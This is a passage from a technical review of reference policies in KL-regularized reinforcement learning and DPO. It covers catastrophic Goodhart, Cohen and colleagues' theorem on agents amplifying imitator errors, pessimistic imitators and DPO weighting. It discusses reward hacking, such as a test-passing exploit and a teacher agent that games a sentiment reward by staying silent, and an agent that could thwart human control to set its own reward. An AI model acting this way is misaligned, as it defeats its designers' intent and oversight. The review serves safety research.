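### Planning for the worst compatible reward

Liu and colleagues extend the approach by considering every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these. With the proxy standardized under the reference, write g for the average proxy reward of the new policy. The worst-case improvement, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

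r · g − √(1 − r²) · √[χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) − g²].

This bound differs from the earlier one by subtracting g². Part of the policy's movement directly increases proxy reward, and the correlation already determines that part's effect on true reward. Only the effect of the remaining movement is uncertain and could be unfavourable. In the three-action example, the guarantee for the policy that leaves the exploit alone rises from 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations. For the policy that raises the exploit's probability to 1%, the formula gives −0.57, which matches the actual result exactly.

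Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in the same five environments, and their method had much better worst-case scores in four. In traffic the worst case was −268 standard deviations, compared with about −19,600 for ORPO, and in glucose monitoring it was −1.7, compared with −27.5. These figures exclude visits to state-action pairs that the reference never reaches, where the true reward has no lower limit. In traffic, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04% of its time on such pairs, and the new method's policy spent none.

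Results on the actual true reward were mixed. The new method did better in the pandemic task (−11.01 against −12.84) and slightly better in glucose monitoring, while ORPO did better in traffic (−666 against −750), the grid world and RLHF. One would expect this from a method that guards against rewards that mostly don't occur. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features scored −9.90 in the pandemic task, the best of the three. But its worst-case score fell when the evaluation allowed the true reward to include a feature missing from training.

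The method also needs a value for r, and the choice makes a large difference. In traffic, training with r set to 0.3 and 0.4 gave true rewards of −750 and −733. Values of 0.2 and 0.5 gave −1,313 and −1,034, both worse than the reference's −1,004. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference's behaviour, computing a confidence interval for r and setting r to its lower end. As the three-action example shows, this works only if the sample is large enough to include the rare, harmful cases. Liu and colleagues took their reference policies from the published ORPO code, so their experiments don't vary the reference either.

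### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A correct reference can still fail to protect the true reward if the proxy's errors are sometimes enormous. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward U as the sum of the true value V and an error X, so U = V + X. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, this probability falls at least exponentially fast.

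"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The construction raises the total probability of all outputs whose reward exceeds a high threshold t to c/t. Since each of these outputs has a reward above t, together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/p), where p is the total probability of these outputs under the reference. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

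For instance, if p is 1/t³, a gain c of 10 requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at a threshold of one million. If p were e^(−t), the same gain would require about 10 nats at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for light-tailed rewards in general, the possible gain goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, then as the divergence approaches zero, the proxy reward of a policy of this kind grows without limit while its true value rises no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The policy behaves like the reference almost all the time but occasionally produces an output with a huge error. Making the reference more accurate doesn't prevent this, and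 neither does applying the KL penalty to occupancy measures. A chi-squared penalty does block this construction if the reward has a finite variance, because the penalty then doesn't shrink to zero.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed penalty strength, the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, perhaps along with the true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy under that constraint can gain more reward by making its rare hacks more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good. Bounding the reward removes this problem but can create another when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with clipped profits gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

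To see whether current reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards, they scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, for Pythia on the random sequences and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's results on the random sequences were ambiguous.

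Sampling gives little information about extreme rewards, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. The theorem describes reward gains that require far less divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light tails in the reward suggest but do not prove light tails in the error.

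Light tails are reassuring only if the reward's error is also independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, so the answers a reward model overrated most tended to be bad.

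## References learned by imitating a trusted policy

To keep a system close to people they trust, designers have to use a learned imitation of those people as the reference. The imitation may give too much probability to things the demonstrators would never do, which a policy trained for reward can exploit. It may also be far too certain in situations the demonstrations don't cover, and the penalty for departing from the reference then makes the policy copy a guess.

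### Close to the imitation, far from the demonstrator

Imitation training usually minimizes the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each demonstrated action. Apart from a constant, this average is KL(trusted ‖ imitation). Regularized training then keeps KL(trained ‖ imitation) small. But the designers care about KL(trained ‖ trusted), which Cohen and colleagues show can be infinite no matter how small the other two are.

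Their example has a single yes-or-no action. Suppose the trusted policy never takes it and the imitation takes it 1% of the time. Then KL(trusted ‖ imitation) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If the trained policy copies the imitation exactly, its divergence from the imitation is zero, but its divergence from the trusted policy is infinite because it sometimes takes an action that the trusted policy never takes. The same holds for any probability above zero.

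This kind of error barely changes the imitation loss. In the three-action example, the misspecified reference makes the exploit ten times as likely as it should be, but this raises the average loss by only 0.007 nats per task. A developer comparing two imitation models on fresh demonstrations could easily miss a difference that small, even though the error makes the exploit about eight times as common after training with β = 0.5.

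### A theorem about unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues work out how far an agent can amplify such an error under a KL budget, a cap on its total divergence from the reference, when the reference is an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computer program that outputs probabilities for the next action, and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2^(−n). It reweights the programs by how well they have predicted the demonstrators' actions so far, and its prediction is the weighted average of theirs. No computer can compute this exactly, but it is a standard model of a predictor that gives simpler hypotheses more prior weight and excludes none.

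After the demonstrations, an agent takes over and maximizes a utility function U. Let E be an event that has never happened before. Theorem 1 states that when E occurs, for any target utility v below the maximum, some policy achieves more than v while its divergence from the imitator, over everything it does from then on, is at most Δ · ln 2 nats, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the thing in brackets, ξ is the probability that the Bayesian model gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. (The theorem as printed divides by ln 2, which is a looser bound. The proof gives the version here.)

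The proof constructs the policy by adding an instruction to each program in the imitator's mixture to behave as before until E happens, then search for a policy with utility above v and follow it. The addition takes at most Δ bits, so the modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's prior weight. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no number of demonstrations can favour one over the other. Since every program has a modified version, these versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E occurs. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it, which bounds the log ratio and hence the divergence.

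If Δ were 50 bits, the agent would use at most 35 nats of its budget once and could then maximize utility for as long as it ran. The bound has no term for how careful the demonstrators were or how long the agent acts afterwards. An agent that has not yet encountered a new event can wait for one, using none of its budget while it copies the imitator.

### The premises behind the theorem

Whether this is dangerous depends on several premises, some more secure than others. The most secure is that an imitator in a new situation must assign some probability to behaviour the demonstrators would never show, because it has no evidence about that situation and would be overconfident if it ruled the behaviour out.

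The argument also assumes that the agent finds the policy. An ideal optimizer with a large enough budget will find this policy or one with higher utility. Real training algorithms may find neither, just as they may not find the policies that Kwa and colleagues constructed for heavy-tailed rewards.

The argument also requires near-optimal policies to be simple, and this step depends most on the idealization. "Search for whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction, and a utility function that adds up rewards is also short. The term K(v·ξ) is less obviously small, since the probability of a long history is an arbitrary-looking number. Cohen and colleagues point out that v can be chosen to make the product simple, perhaps by giving up some utility. But Solomonoff induction counts only a program's length, not its running time. A search through all policies has a short description but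 is far too slow to run, so a neural network might give it far less weight than it has in the theorem.

Finally, the theorem is a safety concern only if the policy that achieves the highest utility is harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure maximal reward only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward, and that is clever enough to recognize this.

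More demonstrations help surprisingly little. They affect the bound mainly through K(E), because an event that has already happened no longer counts as new and the agent must wait for one that takes longer to describe. Proposition 2 states that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the arrival of time step T, which is always new and is simple to describe when T is a round number.

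The agent need not wait long, although the proposition sets no limit on the wait. A power of two always lies between t and 2t, and describing it takes little more than its exponent. Going from a million steps of demonstrations to a trillion doubles that exponent from about 20 to about 40, which adds roughly one bit to the description and 0.7 nats to the bound. Cohen and colleagues see a practical counterpart in self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

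Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make things worse. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that when designers cap this distance, the only actions whose probability rises are those that maximize expected utility, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself. In the three-action example, a cap of 0.05 lets the policy move five percentage points from the ordinary reply to the exploit, raising the exploit from 0.1% to 5.1% and leaving the proper fix at 9.9%. The exploit would reach 5% even if the reference gave it zero probability, which a finite KL limit would never allow.

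### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text, generated the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy. A separate classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher received that score as reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

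They first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat but couldn't make it work. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty stopped mattering, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built the limit into the policy network, with a budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. They kept three agents at each budget, after discarding a fourth 10-nat agent that earned much less reward.

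With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tends to draw an empty line from the student, which the classifier rates as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. Empty lines also leave room for many more turns. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several silent exchanges, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns, which again used budget only once. With 10 nats, it shifted toward the same behavior but could not force the student into silence.

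GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's transcript better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It also rated the base model more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of comparisons.

Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the divergence allowed per token, but it did not make the teacher behave more normally. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence over an episode, because an agent can diverge once to change the subject of the base model's predictions and benefit for the rest of the text.

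The experiment is stronger evidence about the budget than about the reference. A budget of ten nats lets the agent always do something that the reference does only once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. If they are right, the base model overestimates how often this happens. But they are guessing, since nobody can compute how likely the people who wrote the training text were to produce such a conversation. Even with a perfectly accurate reference, a poor reward could have led the teacher to some other rare behaviour.

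The experiment also doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. In the theorem, the policy is simple because it maximizes the reward. Silence probably maximizes the reward in this experiment, but it is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that Mixtral is not explicitly Bayesian and that both it and the training process were too weak to show the full failure. They defend Solomonoff induction as a formal picture of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so if it fails, predictors that come closer to it may fail too.

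### References that are too certain

The opposite error appears in robotics, where actions are continuous quantities such as the torque on a joint. The usual imitation policy is a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over actions. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that this variance collapses towards zero in states far from the demonstrations, so the reference is most confident where it has the least data. This happens because training fits the network only to the demonstrated states and does nothing to keep the variance high elsewhere.

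For one action, let the trained policy have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference μ₀ and σ₀. The divergence is

KL(trained ‖ reference) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½.

The reference's variance is in the denominator, so a small variance magnifies any disagreement about the mean. It also magnifies the gradient, which sets the direction of each training update. The reference's contribution to the gradient at action a is proportional to (a − μ₀)/σ₀². Suppose a robot's hand has slipped off a door handle, a state that no demonstration contains, and the right torque differs from the reference's mean by 0.5. With σ = 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

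| Reference's standard deviation | KL divergence (nats) | Pull towards the reference's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

In the last row, the penalty outweighs any ordinary reward, so the policy has to copy the reference's guess, which isn't based on any data. Steps of that size also make training unstable.

Rudner and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing a reference policy's means at values that achieved 60% of the best achievable performance and setting its variance by hand to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and the returns dropped or became erratic. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

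Several obvious repairs failed. Setting a minimum variance stops the explosion but leaves the policy tied to bad guesses, and all the network references in the main experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01. Rewarding the imitation policy for spreading its predictions helped partially, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them. Averaging several separately trained networks, a common way to estimate uncertainty, didn't fully prevent the collapse either. A Laplace distribution, which gives extreme actions more probability than a Gaussian does, softened the gradients, but the agent learned nothing useful in the two robot hand tasks.

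A Gaussian process worked as the reference policy. This statistical model predicts an action by comparing the current state with the recorded ones. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and rises to a preset level elsewhere. In a simulated door-opening task with 25 demonstrations, an agent with this reference reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, a quarter of what the best earlier method needed. To isolate the cause, Rudner and colleagues gave every reference the Gaussian process's means and changed only the variances. The means alone achieved a success rate of about 80%. Adding variances from neural networks led to success rates of at most 20%, while adding those from the Gaussian process led to nearly 100%. The Gaussian process slows training modestly on small datasets and more on larger ones. On a running task, an epoch of training took 16 seconds instead of 12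 with 1,000 recorded steps, and 47 instead of 12 with 15,000.

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, get a similar effect from a neural network. They give it a wide final layer with a periodic activation function, so its predictions approximately return to a chosen prior away from the data. They then use the cloned policy as the KL reference for further training, because training with a uniform reference produced policies that diverged.

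These remedies make the reference permissive in unfamiliar states, and whether that is desirable depends on the reward. Rudner and colleagues rewarded the agent for actually opening the door, so freedom to explore could only help. Cohen and colleagues worry about rewards that go wrong in exactly those unfamiliar states. There, a permissive reference doesn't keep the agent from harmful actions, because a Gaussian spread over every possible torque gives some probability to the harmful ones.

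### An imitator that asks for help

A reference can avoid both errors if it is allowed to give no answer. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that acts only as far as the plausible models of the demonstrator agree, and otherwise hands the decision to the demonstrator. It ranks its models by posterior weight. A model belongs to the "top set" if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

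Suppose there are two models of a programmer, and the threshold α is 0.05.

| | Weight | A (ordinary) | B (good) | C (exploit) | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Bayesian average | – | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The ordinary Bayesian imitator assigns the exploit a probability of 1%, which an agent can then amplify, whereas the pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability because, under one plausible model, the programmer would never do it.

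Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as the reference for KL-regularized training, and the guarantee takes one line to prove. If the true demonstrator is in the top set, the minimum is never higher than the demonstrator's own probability for any action. A lower reference probability makes the divergence larger, so

KL(trained ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(trained ‖ demonstrator).

Any policy within budget for the imitator is therefore within the same budget for the demonstrator. The switching programs of Theorem 1 no longer have an effect, since their weight doesn't raise the probability that the reference assigns to anything. Cohen and colleagues sum up the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The trained agent must also be able to decline to act, since otherwise there might be no policy within the budget. Giving zero utility to any history in which it declines would encourage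 it to act whenever it is allowed to.

The condition about the top set holds at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator, so α has to be well below w. In the programmer example, an α of 0.2 would have left out Model 2, and the guarantee would fail if Model 2 were the true demonstrator. Nobody knows w in practice, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general way to estimate it. They also assume that the true demonstrator is among the models, which they concede is often unrealistic for human demonstrators.

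A cautious imitator has to ask questions, but the sum over all time of its cubed probability of asking has a finite expected value, at most |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12) for |A| possible actions. The probability of asking therefore shrinks, though perhaps slowly. If it fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum would still be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. Because α must be below w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w.

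In a simulated travel agency, the imitator did far better than its bound guarantees. It had about half a million models of an employee who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom would quit on strong evidence that the recommendations no longer followed their tastes. With α at 10^(−14), the imitator asked the employee about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound for this case is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to constrain a run of that length.

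A reference policy that excludes anything the demonstrator might not do also excludes good ideas that nobody has had yet. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work objects that one can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if one would not take the same steps oneself. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They claim that their method could give "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but they don't offer a way to reach the best possible performance.

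### Approximations

The exact imitator is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues had no approximation to test. They suggest replacing the top set with an ensemble of separately trained models, but hesitate to endorse this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. Rudner and colleagues' results support the same caution, because the members of the ensembles they tried could agree closely in states that none of them had been trained on.

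Roboticists already use disagreement as a signal to ask for help. EnsembleDAgger, a method described in *CubeDAgger* (2025), treats a situation as safe only if an ensemble's predictions have a small spread and their average is close to the expert's action. This comparison requires the expert to supply an action at every step, and the ensemble acts on its average prediction rather than on a minimum, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

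The most similar method for language models comes from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025). It uses k models, and the designers assume that at least s of them are safe but don't know which. The method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give this answer, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it abstains. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. With s = 1 and a single round, the probability of giving a particular answer is exactly the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. This is the pessimistic rule, except that the method abstains instead of asking a question.

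Consensus sampling, unlike the exact imitator, can run on existing models because it needs only samples and probabilities. But Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in the answers they give, and that risk can accumulate over repeated use. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, found that the method abstains often enough to make it less useful, and proposed a variant that always answers. The pessimistic imitator can't use this fix, because its proof requires that it never give an answer a higher probability than the lowest any of its models gives. When the models disagree, those lowest probabilities sum to less than one, so it must sometimes abstain. Consensus sampling filters the outputs of finished models rather than regularizing a model in training. No published experiment seems to have trained a language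 model with a pessimistic imitator, or a close approximation of one, as its reference.

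## The reference in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, without a separate reward model. It is designed to reach the same optimum as KL-regularized RLHF, so it needs a reference, usually the fine-tuned model that training starts from. The loss compares the trained model with the reference on every pair. When the reference gives the worse answer more probability, this comparison weakens the push toward the better answer.

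### From the best policy to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the reward for which a policy π* is optimal, β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) plus a constant for each prompt. They put it into the standard model of human comparisons, which depends only on the difference in reward between the answers y_w and y_l:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

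The constant cancels in the subtraction, so the preference probability depends only on π* and the reference. DPO puts the policy in training in place of π* and maximizes the probability of the preferences that people actually recorded. Write Δ for the policy's margin, ln π(y_w) − ln π(y_l), and Δ_ref for the same margin under the reference. The loss for one pair is

−ln σ( β (Δ − Δ_ref) ).

Training raises the policy's margin Δ on each pair with a strength proportional to the weight σ( −β (Δ − Δ_ref) ). This weight is one half when the policy's margin equals the reference's, and it shrinks as the policy's margin rises above the reference's. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

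The choice of reference doesn't limit which preferences DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function corresponds to some policy for a given reference, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The reference does change how far the policy must move to express a preference and how much weight each preference pair has during training.

### When the reference ranks a pair wrongly

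Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy's margin is −2, meaning the policy gives the worse answer about seven times the probability of the better one. The loss on this pair depends on the reference.

| Reference's margin | β (Δ − Δ_ref) | Modelled probability that people prefer the better answer | Weight on the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| +5 | −0.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

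The policy makes the same mistake in every row, but the loss corrects it most weakly when the reference made it too. With a reference margin of −5, the policy has improved on the reference by 3 nats, so the loss counts the pair as partly satisfied. With a reference margin of +5, the policy has fallen 7 nats behind the reference, and the gradient is about one and a half times as large.

At this β the difference is moderate, but whole answers can differ by far more than 5 nats. With a reference margin of −50, the weight would be 0.008, so the pair would have almost no effect on training.

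Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often training corrects pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. They trained three language models with DPO on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, they tracked which answer had the higher probability in each of 1,000 training pairs. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening margins that were already correct.

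A theorem in the same paper explains how this can happen. If the reference favours the worse answer by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls to −ln σ(βc). If the policy begins as a copy of the reference, the loss on every pair starts at ln 2, or about 0.693. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.474 when c is 5 and to 0.007 when c is 50. The average loss can therefore fall substantially while the badly ranked pairs stay wrong.

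Even the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective ranks some of these pairs incorrectly. Chen and colleagues show that if a share α of people prefer the better answer, the optimum has a margin of Δ_ref + ln( α / (1 − α) ) / β. With a reference margin Δ_ref of −5 and β = 0.1, this margin is −0.9 if 60% of people prefer the better answer and +3.5 if 70% do. But this accounts for little of the failure. Zephyr 7B, a model trained with DPO, ranked 42% of the pairs in one dataset correctly, while the exact optimum would typically rank about 99% correctly.

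### Premature satisfaction

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call a pair "pessimistic" if the reference gives the worse answer more probability. They call the weakened correction "premature satisfaction", meaning that the weight falls as soon as the policy does better than the reference, even if the policy still favors the worse answer. In their example, where β is 1, the reference's margin is −3 and the policy's is −1, the weight is only 0.12.

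A better reference reduces the problem but still leaves many pairs pessimistic. Yuan and colleagues computed the reference margin for every training pair in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons, using three versions of Llama 3 8B. About 45% of the pairs were pessimistic even under the most thoroughly trained version, which had already learned from preference data.

The 45% figure partly reflects length, because longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that the better answer is usually the longer one, so a reference can be "pessimistic" about a pair without favouring the content of the worse answer. This pessimism affects the DPO weight whatever its cause, but the 45% figure doesn't measure how often the reference favours worse content.

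The proposed fix, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces Δ_ref in the loss with max{0, Δ_ref}. Pairs that the reference ranks correctly keep the ordinary DPO loss. For pessimistic pairs, the loss treats the reference as neutral, so the weight stays above one half until the policy itself ranks the pair correctly. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.73.

One experiment isolated the change by training Llama 3 8B from the same starting point with identical settings, once with DPO and once with HyPO. The HyPO model ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for the DPO model, and won 55.9% of direct comparisons between the two models' answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own, the length-adjusted win rate was 28.8% with HyPO and 24.3% with DPO.

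The paper's headline result is a larger improvement over DPO, averaging 41.2% in relative terms across four models and two benchmarks. But this version of HyPO also uses a better reference and requires an extra margin between the two answers. On the Llama models, removing both additions lowered performance by 4.2 percentage points on average, while standard DPO was 8.9 points behind the full method. The change to the loss therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain on these models.

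HyPO follows the preference label over the reference whenever the two disagree, which is a mistake if the label is wrong. In the three-action example, suppose a rater sees the tests pass and marks the exploit C as better than the proper fix B. The intended reference gives C odds of 1 to 99 against B, so the pair counts as pessimistic. With β = 0.5 and a policy that starts as a copy of the reference, DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.5 and HyPO gives it 0.91. HyPO's weight doesn't fall to 0.5 until the exploit is as likely as the fix under the policy. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify such errors. If a designer chose the reference because it imitates trusted people, its influence could matter most on pairs like this one.

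### Penalty strength and stronger references

Lowering β is a simpler way to reduce the reference's influence. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, Tulu 2 and one from the Mistral family, using each model's initial version as its reference. The Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.0 at β = 0.1, the value used in earlier work, to 16.3 at 0.01, then fell to 12.4 at 0.005. Tulu 2 did best at 0.02, scoring 10.5. At 0.01 it scored 7.9, lower than the 8.5 it scored before training, and at 0.005 its output degenerated.

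The models kept getting better at ranking recorded pairs as their answers got worse. At β = 0.005, the Mistral model ranked 70% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 61% at the β that gave the best answers. Chen and colleagues similarly found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were near their starting values, but moved in opposite directions later.

A model can rank the pairs well but still write badly, because the DPO loss doesn't measure the KL divergence on text that the model generates. The model affects the loss only through the relative probability of the two recorded answers. If both become ten times less likely, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability may go to texts that nobody compared. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that DPO generally lowered token probabilities and changed a few of them by very large amounts. The probability of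 the token that ends an answer fell the most, and weaker penalties generally led to longer answers.

They also tried two stronger models as references. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score at any β.

| Model in training | Before training | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
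| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama 3 was by far the strongest model in the comparison (it scored 34.4), yet it was a worse reference for Mistral 7B than Mistral 7B itself. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained. The helpful reference for Mistral 7B came from the same base model, and Tulu 2 descends from an earlier Llama. With these matched references the best β was 1, at least 50 times the best value with each model as its own reference, because a stronger penalty does less harm when the reference is a better model.

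The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two models and four pairings. For Tulu 2, the gain from Llama 3 was only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance on a test of this size. The paper has no good measure of similarity between models, so a developer can't yet use its rule to predict which reference will help.

One way to get a strong reference that certainly resembles the model is to make it from the model. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, train a model on preference pairs, then return to the original model and train it again on the same pairs, with the first result as the reference. Across Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B models, this raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.5 points on average. (Other methods update the reference repeatedly during training.)

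Pan and colleagues value the same weighting that Yuan and colleagues want to remove. With an ordinary reference, every pair starts with a weight of one half. If the reference has already learned from the data, pairs it learned well start with more weight and pairs it still gets wrong start with less. Pan and colleagues prefer to train less on the pairs it gets wrong, which they consider too difficult for the model or in conflict with what it is learning. Yuan and colleagues consider these pairs uncorrected mistakes. Both methods improved benchmark scores, so the pairs probably include some of each kind. Yuan and colleagues' full method combines the two ideas by using a reference already trained on preferences and ignoring its margin on pessimistic pairs.

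A reference made this way is much less useful as a safeguard. It learned from the same comparisons as the policy, so both are likely to have learned any error that raters made consistently.

### Pairs that another model wrote

In the original method, the reference model generates both answers in every pair. Developers often use public datasets of answers from other models instead. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated those answers as the reference if it is available. Otherwise, they fine-tune a model on the preferred answer in each pair and use it as the reference, which brings the reference closer to the data.

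*P²-DPO* (2026) argues that DPO cannot learn from a better answer to which the reference gives almost no probability. Its reason is that the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's grows without limit as the reference's probability approaches zero, so the weight on the pair vanishes. This can't be right at the start of ordinary training, when the policy is a copy of the reference, because the ratio is then 1 and the weight is one half, however unlikely the answer is. But the weight can become very small later in training. If the reference's log-probability for the better answer is 50 nats below that for the worse one and β is 0.1, the weight has fallen to 0.007 by the time the policy makes the two answers equally likely.

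The source of the answers also affects what DPO learns from them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that the policy with the lowest loss is the reference reweighted to favor answers that appear more often as the better answer than as the worse one. If one model wrote all the better answers and another wrote all the worse ones, DPO makes the first model's habits more likely, whether or not people like them.

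*InCo-DPO* (2025) describes such a trial, in which leading models wrote the better answers and the model in training wrote the worse ones. The model did worse than when it was trained on its own answers alone, even though the researchers had removed pairs in which the leading model's answer scored lower.

More data doesn't necessarily fix this. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers and unlimited comparisons. Depending on which pairs are most common, DPO learns the desired preference, learns the opposite or leaves the model unchanged. The best source of pairs is also hard to predict. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) tunes it as a setting with six options. In several cases, DPO did better with two random answers from the model than with the best and worst of six.

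### Training without a reference

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) remove the reference from the loss. Their main argument is that a model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference, so training should act on those probabilities directly. They found that after DPO training, in almost half of the pairs where the policy had improved on the reference's margin, the better answer still had the lower average log probability per token.

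SimPO uses that average as the reward. Its loss for one pair is

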